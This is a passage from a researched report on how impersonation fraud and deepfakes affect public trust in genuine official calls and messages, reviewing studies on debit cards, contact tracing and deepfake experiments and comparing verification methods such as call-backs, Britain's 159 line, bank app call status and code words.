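| 17 June | About 1 million | 25% |
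| July | About 800,000 | 20% |
| 24 August | 297,671 | 7–8% |

These figures set an upper limit on how many people still disbelieved the envelope, because they also include cards that had not arrived, had been mistaken for advertising, or had not been used yet for other reasons. They leave out anyone who suspected fraud at first but activated the card later. If the 297,671 dormant cards held $1,200 each, about $357 million was still unused in August, although the owners could order replacement cards.

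The government posted reminders on 2 July, and about half a million people activated their cards between the July and August counts. The letters may have helped, but there was no comparison group, and news coverage had by then described the envelope.

The problem continued when the government sent another round of payments in 2021. TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, identified 294,274 people who had reported that their payment never arrived or had not activated their debit card. That total does not show how many suspected a scam. TIGTA also concluded that the debit card policies had delayed some people's access to their money, according to Accounting Today's *IRS sent over $800M in potentially improper recovery rebate payments*.

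Most people who discarded a card wanted the money and had probably not lost faith in the government, but they doubted the envelope it came in. The Treasury could have removed much of that doubt by announcing the cards earlier and putting its own name on the envelope.

### Health officials who could not get an answer

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American health departments called people who had tested positive to ask whom they might have infected, then called those contacts to tell them to stay at home. A call from an unfamiliar number about one's health and friends resembles a scam in some ways, and it fails if the recipient doesn't answer.

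In a July 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called (*Most Americans don’t answer cellphone calls from unknown numbers*, 2020). Another 67% said they would let it ring but check for a voicemail, and 14% would ignore the voicemail too, Healthcare Innovation reported. In the same survey, 41% said they would not, or probably would not, speak to a public health official who contacted them about COVID-19 by phone or text, according to Medical Xpress (2020).

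These answers describe what people intended to do, but health departments also recorded what happened when they called. Massachusetts officials said at a news conference on 7 May 2020 that people had at first ignored more than half of the calls, though they told Good Morning America that the numbers had since improved.

| Study | People the officials tried to reach | No answer or response | Declined to take part |
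|---|---|---|---|
| New Haven, in *Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Contact Tracing During a Public Health Emergency* | 1,160 people with COVID-19 whom staff telephoned | 17% | 11% |
| Delaware, in *Declines in SARS-CoV-2 Transmission, Hospitalizations, and Mortality After Implementation of Mitigation Measures* | 9,762 people with COVID-19 | 12% | Not given separately |
| Kanu and colleagues, cited in *Contact tracing strategies for infectious diseases* | People whom patients had named as contacts | 14% | 5% |
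| Two North Carolina counties, in *COVID-19 Contact Tracing in Two Counties* | People whom patients had named as contacts | A quarter in one county and nearly half in the other, for any reason | 2–4% of those reached |

In New Haven, 826 of the 1,160 people (71%) gave an interview. The remaining 29% compares with 41% who told Pew they would probably refuse. Pew asked the general public, whereas New Haven's staff phoned people who had just tested positive and had reason to expect a call. Still, as in Hofling's hospital study, people seem to overestimate how firmly they will resist an official on the telephone, whether the official is real or fake.

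An unanswered call is poor evidence of distrust in health departments, because the person never heard the caller claim to be an official. They may distrust unknown numbers or have been asleep. In New Haven, 14% of the people who answered or called back declined after hearing that claim, but some of them may have believed the caller and not wanted to talk.

Unwillingness to help was a separate obstacle. *COVID-19 Case Investigation and Contact Tracing in the US, 2020* (Lash, Moonan and colleagues, 2021) covers 14 health departments that had 74,185 confirmed cases between them. Staff interviewed 59% of these people, and 44% of those interviewed named no contacts. Some had none to name, but others probably wanted to spare their friends a quarantine. People who completed an interview presumably believed the interviewer was genuine, so better proof of identity would have done little to get more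 names from them.

Officials also often failed to reach people for reasons other than distrust. In New Haven, 31% of the 1,705 reported cases had a missing or wrong phone number, more than twice the number in which the person did not answer. Among the 14 departments, those with the most cases interviewed the smallest shares of them, which suggests a shortage of staff.

One rural department interviewed all 40 of its patients, and every one named contacts. Its tracers were trusted local people who often went from door to door. They also had few cases and plenty of time for each, and Lash and colleagues warn against comparing departments directly. But a familiar person at the door gives the resident several trust signals that a distant fraudster cannot copy.

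The debit cards and the contact-tracing calls both predate cheap voice cloning. They show the harm done when people distrust genuine contact, and that ordinary junk mail and scam calls were enough to cause that distrust, but they cannot show that AI has made it worse. That would require the same measurements for later years. Recent surveys cover related topics. The British communications regulator, Ofcom (2025), covers how likely people are to answer calls from unfamiliar numbers, whoever is calling. In a British survey, 28% of people were not confident of recognising a genuine call from their bank, according to The Independent's *People receiving two scam calls each week on average, survey indicates* (2026). The building society Nationwide commissioned that survey while introducing a feature that confirms its own calls, and a bank is not a public body, so the figure is a weak guide to how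 people treat the police.

### Imitations of the FBI's complaint centre

Some victims of online fraud later hear from impostors who claim to work for IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Between December 2023 and February 2025, the FBI received more than 100 reports of this. Almost all the complainants said the impostor claimed to have recovered their money or offered to help recover it. In one version, fraudsters joined online groups for fraud victims, posed as fellow victims, and recommended contacting "Jaime Quin", supposedly the centre's "Chief Director", on Telegram. Quin then asked for access to the victims' finances.

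In September 2025 the FBI warned of copies of the centre's website. By July 2026 fraudsters were advertising one such copy with an AI-generated video in which a senior FBI leader appeared to urge people to file complaints. The FBI said the copy resembled the real site but only its complaint form worked. The form asked for a name, phone number, email address, type of scam and estimated loss. Users were then given a reference number and told that someone would be in touch.

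A fraudster who has those answers can call the victim, quote the reference number and describe the loss correctly. The victim has been expecting such a call, so it seems likely to be genuine. Personal details would normally distinguish the real FBI from a stranger, but they don't help here because the victim gave them to the fraudster.

These victims lost money because they trusted the FBI, and some of them will presumably find it harder to believe the next agent. According to the FBI's published contact rule, IC3 "will never directly communicate with individuals", whether by phone, email or social media, so anyone who claims to be calling from the centre is an impostor. But under the same notice, FBI staff from local field offices, or other police officers, will contact people when investigators need more information. A victim who has filed a complaint may therefore receive a genuine call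 from an FBI agent, and can't use the rule to distinguish it from a fake one.

The 100 reports came from people who noticed the imitation. They don't show how many of those people later ignored a real agent, or how many others didn't complain because they feared reaching a fake site.

### Trust in government after a false disaster

Researchers have tested more directly whether AI fakes damage trust, though mostly with political material on a screen. Ahmed, Masood and colleagues (2025), in *False failures, real distrust*, recruited 303 people in the United States and 310 in Singapore in June 2023. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see either nothing or a social media post with an AI-generated still image of a collapsed bridge, set near Detroit for the Americans and in western Singapore for the Singaporeans. They then asked participants how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, with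 the statement "I do not trust the government to do the right thing".

Americans who saw the bridge averaged 3.48, against 3.19 for those who did not. The gap was 0.24 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium by convention. In Singapore the averages were 2.46 and 2.51, which is no real difference.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that Singaporeans trust their government more, know their small country well enough to notice that no bridge had fallen, and rarely see such failures. These are reasonable guesses, but the evidence that the two countries differ at all is weak. If the image had the same effect in both countries, chance would still produce a gap this large between the measured effects about one time in twelve, according to a rough calculation from the published averages.

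A larger problem is that the comparison group saw nothing, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of AI from the effect of bad news. A true report of a collapsed bridge might have raised distrust just as much. The researchers did not check whether people found the picture realistic, and they measured trust with a single question. More educated Americans showed less distrust after seeing the bridge, which may mean that education protects people, but the result was borderline statistically significant. Scores on a short reasoning test made no difference.

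Any such damage may also be brief. *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which Hameleers and colleagues showed more than 3,000 Americans and Dutch people either a genuine political speech or a deepfake. In the deepfakes, the American politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol, or the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma seemed to rant against immigrants. Viewers found the fakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of the politicians afterwards. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but did not repair the reputations. By the end of the week, most of the ill feeling had faded on its own.

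A government department that impostors imitate might similarly lose some goodwill, even among people who knew the call was fake. But the participants saw a politician apparently saying something vile, while most impostors sound polite and correct until they ask for money. People might also resent the fraudster rather than the department.

### Genuine footage dismissed as fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a person caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested it with real scandals of former American politicians. Among people who had read about a scandal, politicians who falsely blamed misinformation won more support than those who apologised or said nothing. Among people who had watched or heard the evidence, claiming that nobody could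 tell what was true any more did not help, and blaming political opponents helped a little at most.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that this result came partly from using videos people already knew. They showed 182 people in Germany, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, and asked them to imagine that it had come with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement in which the politician apologised, and half read one in which the politician claimed the video was a deepfake. Both statements were fictitious.

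| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | After an apology | After the deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| First politician's ability to lead | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Second politician's ability to lead | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the first video was manipulated | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the second video was manipulated | 3.32 | 4.12 |

After the researchers controlled for which politician people saw, the politician's response explained 22% of the remaining variation in leadership ratings and 11% of that in belief about the video. These are large effects for one short paragraph of text. However, the researchers attributed only 0.20 points of the 1.22-point gain in leadership ratings, about a sixth, to people's belief that the footage was fake.

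The apology probably accounts for much of the rest. A politician who apologises for being drunk at work has confirmed the accusation, so the comparison measures the harm of confessing as well as the benefit of lying. A third group that read no statement would have separated the two effects. The participants also knew little about either politician and could not vote in Texas or Connecticut, so they had little other information to weigh against the denial.

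The false claim did not reduce trust in the media, although people who thought the video was manipulated tended to trust the media less. Suspecting the video may have lowered their trust, or they may have suspected it because they already distrusted the media.

Outside the laboratory, people have called genuine recordings fake without prompting from politicians. Some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that the video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake. *Do deepfake videos undermine our epistemic trust?* examined tweets about the war in Ukraine and found users who called real footage deepfakes, or used the word as an insult for anything they disliked, though the researchers could not estimate how common this was. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, similarly describes how a general suspicion of deepfakes lets people reject accurate information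 that does not suit them.

Police officers can also mistake genuine material for a fake. In Pennsylvania, they accused a woman of faking a video of teenage cheerleaders vaping to get them thrown off their team. Forensic experts later found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye".

Both sides of an official call could benefit from the liar's dividend. A person who ignored a genuine summons can say they thought the call was a scam, and an officer who made an improper demand can claim that an impostor made it. Both excuses have become more plausible because people often mistake human voices for AI, and a listener's memory of the voice would do little to show who was telling the truth. None of these experiments tested such a case.

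### Warnings that make people doubt everything

Governments, banks and the FBI warn the public about deepfakes, hoping that people will reject fakes but still accept genuine material. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested whether warnings have this effect in two online experiments with Americans in 2020. The warning was a short text above a video, saying that computer scientists were increasingly concerned about deepfakes and that software could make people appear to say things they never said.

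In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor playing a politician who promised to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Some saw the original recording and others saw a deepfake in which software had replaced the actor's face. People who had read the warning agreed more strongly that the video was fake, by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the deepfake (d = 0.3) and by 0.73 points for the genuine recording (d = 0.5). The two increases did not differ significantly, so the warning made people more doubtful of both videos without making them better at telling real from fake.

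The second experiment used a genuine 2002 clip of Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion, an unusual position for a Republican. All 1,925 participants knew he was a Republican. Among those who received a warning, 34.6% agreed that the video was fake, compared with 24.2% of those who did not. Average agreement rose by only 0.26 points (d = 0.2), but the warning also reduced the share who said that Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points.

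Viewers may take a warning directly above a clip as a hint that this particular clip is suspect, a hint that a bank poster or a news report does not give. Ternovski and colleagues measured belief within minutes and do not know how quickly the effect wears off. On the other hand, a person who hears about voice cloning every week gets much more exposure than one paragraph provides. The researchers caution against assuming that every kind of warning would backfire.

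Some other warnings have done better. A researcher writing in The Conway Daily Sun reported that written information and interactive games both improved people's ability to spot political deepfakes. But in the experiment by Hameleers and colleagues, tips on questioning news sources had almost no measurable effect. The content of a warning probably matters. Telling people that voices can be copied gives them a reason to doubt every voice, whereas telling them that no police force asks for payment in bitcoin lets them reject a false officer without rejecting most genuine ones.

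### Evidence that deepfakes add little

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that people were not especially prone to believe deepfakes, which weakens the case for accepting the side effects of heavy warnings. In autumn 2020, they surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 5,750 Americans and showed them a news feed that resembled Facebook. Some participants saw an invented scandal about the politician Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a written story or a sketch by an impersonator. Others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or nothing false.

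The deepfake video and the text each deceived 42% of those who saw them, and the audio deceived 44% of those who heard it, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video lowered opinions of Warren only slightly more than the other formats did, and the difference was not significant. This agrees with the scam-call experiment by Heiding and colleagues, in which the story mattered more than the voice. A sceptic could therefore argue that deepfakes give people little new reason to doubt officials, since written lies already deceived people about as often.

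Not every study gets this result. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, showed 2,085 people fake evidence of scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice, and found that the videos substantially damaged reputations but text-only versions did not. Taking a call also differs from reading a news feed, because a person on a video call with a fake judge has to answer him, as the Indian cases show, while a reader can scroll past a deepfake.

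Barari and colleagues then asked the same people to sort eight news videos into genuine and fake. People easily spotted the more sensational fakes. 89% recognised a false resignation by President Trump, while 21% recognised a dull remark on tax by Hillary Clinton. A fake official asking someone to confirm an address is more like the Clinton clip than the Trump one.

Party loyalty affected how people judged genuine videos more than how they judged fakes. People were more likely to reject footage that showed something they would rather not believe. Half of the Republicans accepted a genuine recording of Barack Obama hinting at a deal with the Russian president after an election, compared with 20% of the Democrats. A genuine clip of Trump urging Americans to take precautions against COVID-19 was accepted by 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats.

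Genuine officials often bring unwelcome news, such as a fine, a summons or an order to stay at home for two weeks. If people doubt a real clip because it embarrasses their party, they may also doubt a real tax demand because they do not want to pay it, and knowing about deepfakes gives them a plausible excuse. However, the evidence concerns political identity. People can be penalised for wrongly ignoring a tax demand but not for wrongly rejecting a political video, which should make them more careful about the tax demand.

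### From doubt to action

The table sets the studies side by side according to what they measured.

| Evidence | Trust in an institution | Belief that something particular was genuine | Willingness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debit card counts, 2020 | Not measured | Only indirectly, since people who doubted the card would not activate it | Observed |
| Contact-tracing records, 2020 | Not measured | Not separated from other reasons for refusing | Observed |
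| Pew Research Center | Not in the figures above | Not measured | Stated as an intention |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Government, one question | Not measured | Not measured |
| Grohmann and colleagues | News media, two questions | A genuine video | Not measured |
| Ternovski and colleagues | Not measured, though they asked about confidence in political videos | Genuine and fake videos | Only an intention to vote |
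| Barari and colleagues | Not measured, though they asked about feelings towards a politician | Genuine and fake videos | Not measured |

Only the debit cards and the contact-tracing calls were real official contacts. None of the deepfake experiments put participants in touch with an official, so their results apply to official contact only if people who doubt a video clip would also doubt a telephone call, and people who doubt a call would refuse what the caller asks. Either assumption could be wrong. In Figueiredo's experiment, many volunteers suspected that the caller was software and gave away the secret anyway.

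That experiment also provides the closest available evidence that warnings make people less cooperative with honest callers, but its volunteers were playing a role, and the harmless caller was presented as a business partner, not an official.

A public body could run a better test with calls it has to make anyway. A health department might send half the people on its list a general warning about cloned voices a few days before ringing them, send the other half nothing, and compare how many in each group agreed to an interview. It would need about 1,350 people in each group to detect a fall from New Haven's 71% to 66%. The warning would make some people more likely to refuse a call that matters to their health, so the department could reasonably test only warnings that other agencies were already sending to the public.

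Police forces could study disbelief in genuine officers without running an experiment. Most of the cryptocurrency fraud victims whom the FBI contacted in 2025 did not know that they had been cheated, so they had good reason to suspect that an agent bringing unexpected bad news about their savings was a fraudster. If agents recorded how many people hung up or asked for proof, the FBI could compare the yearly number of disbelieved agents with its count of impostors.

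## Checking a caller through a second channel

Someone who cannot tell whether a caller is a real officer can hang up, find the organisation's number themselves and ask whether it called them. In Italy, Singapore, Tennessee and North Carolina, a check of this kind, by phone or in person, exposed an impostor, though some of the victims had already paid.

### The call-back

The check has five steps:

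1. Ask for the caller's name, department and reference number, then end the call.
2. Find the organisation's number without the caller's help, for example on the back of a bank card or on an official website.
3. Ring that number.
4. Quote the reference and ask whether the organisation made the call, and why.
5. Do only what the person who answers confirms.

The FBI's notice of September 2026 tells people to verify an officer's identity through official public contact details, never through those the caller supplies. Ofcom gives similar advice in Britain. The Australian bank Westpac tells customers who are unsure about a call to ask for a reference number, hang up and call the bank's published number.

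Pothapala, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *BVI*, point out that during a suspicious call, a person can judge only by how the caller sounds and how well the caller knows the script. Both are now easy to fake. A call-back instead gives the person an answer from the organisation's own records, which a better voice clone cannot change.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a police station can confirm 90% of its genuine calls and wrongly confirms one fake in 1,000. Its confirmation then has a likelihood ratio of 900. If there are four fake calls for every genuine one, confirmation raises the odds that a call is genuine from 1:4 to 225:1. If the station can't confirm the call, the odds fall to about 1:40. Someone who follows the fifth step will then turn away a tenth of the genuine officers because the station kept no record of their calls, so good records matter as much as public caution.

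### How the second channel fails

The procedure works only if the number leads to the real organisation, somebody answers it, and the person is free to hang up.

Hanging up did not always end a call on a British landline. If only the person who received the call put the handset down, the line stayed open for a while, which let people move to a phone in another room. Fraudsters stayed on the line while the victim hung up, picked up again and dialled the bank's real number, then posed as the bank's staff. ISPreview reports that BT, the largest landline provider, once kept lines open for two to three minutes, then cut this to ten seconds and later to two. BT finished the last change in September 2015, according to AOL's *BT tackles 'no hang up' fraudsters* (2015). In *New measures to stop scam calls from abroad*, the consumer organisation Which? still advised people to use a different phone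 or wait at least 15 minutes before calling back.

A simpler way for scammers to defeat the check is to supply a false number. CommBank's *Why scammers pretend to be your bank* (2026) describes text messages and emails that ask customers of the Australian bank to ring a number about a problem with their account. The customer hears hold music and an automated menu before a "specialist" answers. The bank says the fraud works partly because ringing a number feels like the cautious thing to do. Like the people in Chicago who rang the number in the researchers' letter, these customers called back without finding the number themselves.

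Looking up the number online is safer but not foolproof, because a fraudster can buy an advertisement that appears above the genuine result. Fraudsters have already advertised a copy of the FBI complaint centre's website. The best number to call is one the person had before the contact began, such as the one printed on a bank card.

Fraudsters can also contact the real organisation. The police detective Marie Andersson told Cyber Daily that some work in pairs, one phoning the bank posing as the customer while the other phones the customer posing as the bank. Each uses what the other learns to get through security checks. In the Australian Federal Police's *Banks don’t rush, scammers do*, a joint release with CommBank, police call these "tag-team" conversations. The first fraudster might even persuade the bank to open a genuine case, whose reference number the second could then read out. A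 genuine reference number therefore doesn't prove that the bank made the call, so a customer who calls back should ask whether it did.

Some victims never hang up. According to the FBI, impostors may keep a victim on the phone for the whole fraud and forbid them to tell relatives, banks or the police. India's digital arrest callers isolate their victims in a similar way.

The check can fail if the genuine organisation takes too long to answer. Which? tested British banks' fraud lines in March 2022 and waited 10 minutes and 51 seconds on average, as loveMONEY's *Fraud victims 'face lengthy waits and high charges for fraud helpline calls'* reports. First Direct answered in 16 seconds on average and the Co-operative Bank in 31 minutes and 40 seconds. Two calls waited more than an hour. Which?'s *Fraud victims left hanging on the telephone* adds that afternoon calls took longest, at just over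 13 minutes. The test was small, covered only banks and is several years old, but someone threatened with arrest by a supposed officer may not wait even ten minutes.

### A number for every bank

Britain's 159 line lets bank customers check a suspicious call without looking up a number. They hang up, dial 159 and select their bank from a menu. The bank's fraud team then tells them whether the call was genuine, according to MoneyWeek's *159*.

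The 159 line started in September 2021 as a pilot with five banking groups. Which?'s *Can the new 159 anti fraud hotline stop impersonation scams* explained that people could at first dial it only from certain phone networks, and that customers of other banks were told how to contact their own bank. The line now covers 27 brands and 99.2% of British current accounts, according to *Six new brands join 159* by Stop Scams UK, the industry group behind it. The group's *159 passes one million calls* reported that a small number of phone companies had still not connected to the line. Callers pay whatever their phone company charges.

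Daily calls to the line fell from more than 1,600 in the first of these two announcements to more than 1,300 in the second, although six brands had joined in between. Fewer suspicious calls, wider use of bank apps or fading publicity could each explain the fall. At 1,300 calls a day, the line receives about 475,000 a year, fewer than one for every hundred British adults. People in the survey that Nationwide commissioned reported an average of two scam calls a week, so most people who doubt a caller evidently do something else, probably hang up.

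Stop Scams UK does not report how many of the million callers had been talking to a fraudster or how much money the line saved. A Co-operative Bank executive said the bank had received thousands of fraud-related calls through the line, which shows that people at risk use it, though some may have rung after paying.

The line serves banks, so it cannot confirm that a caller is a police officer. It would still help many victims of fake police officers, because a bank's fraud team should recognise a request to move savings to a "safe account" whoever the caller claims to be.

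### Bank apps that show who is calling

Some banks let customers check a call without hanging up. The app of Monzo, a British bank, has a screen where customers can confirm whether they are speaking to its staff (*Making it clear when we're on a call with you*, 2023). Starling's app shows messages such as "We're calling you now" and "We aren't calling you" on both the home screen and the payment screen (*Starling Bank launches call status feature to fight fraud*).

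That placement means people don't have to remember a warning during the call, as they did with the rule in the McDonald's manual and the training in Lahore. If a fraudster is directing a Starling customer to make a transfer, the customer sees the message just before paying, even if they had not thought to check.

Monzo received about 700 fraud reports a month through its call status screen, so customers do use it when they suspect a call. But some of them would have refused to pay anyway, and nobody knows how many others believed the caller and never looked. The status also cannot update on a phone without an internet connection. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), Monzo advises customers who are offline not to speak to anyone claiming to be from the bank until they are back online.

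CommBank staff who call a customer start the check by triggering a security message in the customer's app, as the bank's *What is CallerCheck?* explains. The bank also uses the exchange to confirm that it has reached the right person. CommBank's *CBA cuts scam losses for customers* (2024) reports that customers and staff used the system 3.8 million times in the year to June 2024. Most of those calls were presumably genuine, since only the bank can send the message, so the figure measures confirmed real calls rather than frauds stopped. Customers' scam losses halved that year, but the bank had also begun checking payees' names and sharing intelligence with phone companies, so CallerCheck's share of the improvement is unknown.

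Westpac places some of its calls through its own app. If the customer doesn't answer within 15 seconds, the call becomes an ordinary phone call, and the bank warns that customers may also receive calls outside the app. A call through the app is therefore strong evidence that the bank is calling, but a call outside it is only weak evidence of fraud. Starling's message "We aren't calling you" is more useful to a doubtful customer because it confirms that a call isn't from the bank.

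Paired callers could threaten all these systems. If a bank counted or confirmed calls it received as well as those it made, a fraudster posing as the customer could prompt a genuine message while an accomplice kept the real customer on the phone. CommBank's *Warning as impersonation scams become more sophisticated* (2026) describes pairs who use the two conversations to create convincing "proof", but does not specify what the proof was. An app could prevent this by showing which side made the call and why.

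### Ringing the police back

A call to a police switchboard follows the same five steps, and anyone with a telephone can make it. But the switchboard may confirm only that an officer exists, not that the original call was genuine. If the victim in Rutherford County, Tennessee, had called the sheriff's office and asked only whether Captain Holton worked there, the answer would have been yes. She needed to speak to him or have someone look up the supposed warrant, and her visit achieved this only after she had paid.

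Police forces do not seem to publish how many people phone to check that an officer is genuine, so the evidence consists of individual cases. A large force has more trouble than a sheriff's office in quickly finding out which of its officers made a call. A caller claiming to be a foreign police officer is even harder to check, because few people know which office to phone or speak its language.

### Code words

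Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* saw only one immediate defence, a code word that people agree on in advance and ask for when a call seems wrong. People check the word during the call, so this isn't strictly out-of-band verification, but the protection comes from an earlier conversation that the fraudster did not hear. A code word is free and doesn't depend on a phone company or bank.

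It can also be stolen like any other password. If a fraudster with a clone of a daughter's voice rings her mother and is asked for the word, the fraudster could hang up, ring the daughter in the mother's voice and ask for it. Families can reduce the risk by agreeing that whoever receives a request for money asks for the word and never volunteers it, and by changing the word after each use. No experiment has measured how many people would remember to ask while hearing what sounds like a relative crying.

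Offices could use code words too. The chairman of Fideuram might have discovered the fraud by asking the supposed lawyer for one. A police force can't agree on a code word with everyone it may need to call, so the method suits people who already know each other.

Some obstacles that defeat one kind of check have no effect on another.

| Obstacle | Switchboard | 159 | Status in a bank app | Code word |
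|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fraudster holds a landline open | The call reaches the fraudster | The call reaches the fraudster | No effect | No effect |
| The fraudster supplies a false number | Fails if the person uses it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The fraudster keeps the victim on the line | No call-back | No call-back | The customer can still look | The person can still ask |
| The organisation is slow to answer | Delay | Delay | No effect | No effect |
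| The victim has no doubts | No check | No check | Starling's message still appears before payment | No check |

The app overcomes the most obstacles but has the narrowest reach, because it confirms only one bank's calls, and only to customers with a smartphone and a connection.

### What the American guidelines require

The most detailed rules for second channels cover the reverse case, in which an organisation checks the identity of a member of the public. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Lefkovitz and colleagues, 2025), written for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, sets out these rules for people logging in to online services. But a channel that is too weak to identify a citizen may also be too weak to identify an official.

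In NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, out-of-band authentication uses a device the person holds, which communicates with the organisation over a separate channel. The organisation generates a random code of at least six digits, which works once and expires within ten minutes. The person must copy it from one channel to the other. The second channel may end at the same device as the first, provided the device does not leak information between them. By that standard, a person can call back on the phone that received the suspicious call if the first call has really ended.

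NIST no longer accepts a simpler method in which people compare two codes and press a button to approve the login. Many people approve without comparing, and attackers have sent repeated requests until someone approved one. The same could happen with a bank's confirmation message if customers get used to tapping "yes" whenever one appears.

Even the accepted methods are not "phishing-resistant", because they rely on the person's vigilance to keep secrets from an impostor. A code that someone types or reads out is not tied to a particular session, so an impostor can pass it on to the real organisation. Two fraudsters can do this by telephone if one prompts the bank to send a code and the other asks the customer to read it aloud.

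NIST bars email as a second channel and forbids organisations from identifying people by comparing their voices. It allows the telephone network, but this is the only method in the guidelines with "restricted" status. An organisation that uses the network must accept the risk, explain it to users, offer an unrestricted alternative and plan for when the telephone is no longer acceptable. Before sending a code, it should also consider warning signs such as a recent change of SIM card or the transfer of a number to another phone company.

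These restrictions apply less strongly to call-backs. The warning signs concern a thief who takes over a person's number and receives the codes meant for them. In a call-back, the person dials the organisation, so the thief would have to divert calls to the police station or bank, which is harder. However, a victim who has installed remote access software at the fraudster's request can no longer trust anything on the device, including the bank's app. The guidelines are a stronger argument against genuine organisations' common habit of ringing people and asking them to read out a code. A person who gets used to doing this for the real bank is more likely to do it for an impostor.

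### What ten minutes are worth

A check costs time, and whether it pays depends on how often it prevents a loss. It is worthwhile when:

chance that the call would otherwise end in a loss × size of the loss > cost of the check

Government impersonation complaints to the FBI in 2025 involved an average loss of about $24,600. At $30 an hour, a ten-minute check through a second channel takes $5 worth of time. The check is worth making if more than about one in 4,900 of the calls checked would otherwise end in that loss.

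| Check | Cost | Loss avoided | The check pays if the loss would follow more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-minute call-back | $5 | $24,600 | 1 call in 4,900 |
| The same, plus the 11-minute wait that Which? found | $10.50 | $24,600 | 1 call in 2,300 |
| Ten-minute call-back after a 15-minute pause | $12.50 | $24,600 | 1 call in 2,000 |
| Ten-minute call-back, with the FTC's average loss per report | $5 | $2,500 | 1 call in 500 |
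| Ten-second look at a bank app | $0.08 | $24,600 | 1 call in 295,000 |

The right average is uncertain, since the FBI's figure includes people who lost nothing but probably over-represents people who lost a great deal.

The chance of a loss is also unknown. If one call in five were fake and one in 200 people who received a fake call paid, one call in 1,000 would end in a loss. A call-back would then save $24.60 on average and take $5 worth of time. At the FTC's average loss, it would save only $2.50 and would not be worth making.

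The calculation considers only the person who checks. If 1,000 people ring back in that example, they spend 167 hours to prevent one fraud. Somebody must also answer those calls, and if that costs another $5 each, the total reaches $10,000. If each of the 1,160 people whom New Haven's contact tracers phoned had rung back for ten minutes, answering them would have taken one person nearly five working weeks. Longer queues would then make checking take longer for everyone. Real officers would also lose contact with some people, because not everyone who hangs up will ring back.

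Checking fewer calls would answer most of this objection. People need to call back only when a caller asks for money, information, access or secrecy, since a fraudster must eventually ask for one of these and many honest callers never do. If the 200 fake callers and a tenth of the 800 genuine ones did so, 280 people would call back instead of 1,000, the total cost would fall to $2,800, and the single fraud would still fail. This rule also protects people who don't suspect the caller, provided they remember it.

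Organisations can shorten the time that checking still takes. If a caller gives a reference number at the start, the switchboard does not have to search, and First Direct's 16-second answering time shows that a bank can pick up quickly. Organisations have a reason to pay for this, because people whose calls go unanswered are easier to deceive by someone impersonating the organisation.

### People who depend on the telephone

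Most alternatives to the telephone are designed for people who can see. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind and low-vision Americans prove their identity to government services. They analysed 219 Reddit posts and interviewed people recruited through mailing lists. The paper reports 16 interviewees in some places and 13 in others, too few in either case to show how common each problem is.

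For several interviewees, the telephone was the main accessible way to deal with the Social Security Administration. Websites asked them to photograph an identity card with a precision they could not judge, and one person lost access to an account after every picture failed. Another described leaving a login page to get an emailed code, returning to find the session had expired, and starting again with a new code. At one office, a woman had to say her Social Security number aloud because she could not see the screen.

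Ten of 13 interviewees raised concerns about AI, compared with three of the 219 posts. The interviewers had asked about AI, which explains some of the difference. One participant feared that voice might be both the channel most open to AI attack and the one whose loss would hurt blind people most. Another had stopped answering unknown numbers after an attempted fraud, and so would also miss calls from genuine officials. A third had agreed code words with relatives after fraudsters used AI voices to target older people the participant knew. A neighbour had lost $15,000 in such a fraud.

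These barriers matter for call-backs because an agency usually has to identify callers before it can discuss their case. One interviewee had to answer identity questions on every call. In early 2025, while it was closing offices, the Social Security Administration removed telephone identity checks for many services, so people had to prove their identity online or at an office. After protests, it exempted applications for disability benefits and Medicare. According to an analysis that Oommen and Sharma cite, more than a tenth of older people in 35 states would have to travel over 45 miles to the nearest office.

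An agency that protects itself against voice clones may cut off the people who most need to phone it. NIST's rule that organisations offer an alternative to the telephone helps these callers only if the alternative works without sight. One interviewee had proved their identity by video call, with a trained agent giving directions, but could not find this option at Social Security. Apple's Face ID worked for another because it guides the user by sound and vibration.

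The digits of 159 run diagonally across the keypad, from top left to bottom right, so people who cannot see the screen can find them by touch. To check a caller through a status message in an app, they need a screen reader, which has to speak over the caller. The number's designers may not have had this advantage in mind.

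## Making genuine contact recognisable: Singapore's gov.sg, signed caller ID and published contact rules

With call-backs and bank apps, the person who gets a call has to check whether it is genuine. Public bodies can take on some of that work by making their own contact hard to imitate. Singapore has reserved one sender name for government texts, American phone companies sign statements about the numbers they transmit, and agencies such as the FBI publish what officials will never ask for.

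### A reserved name for government texts

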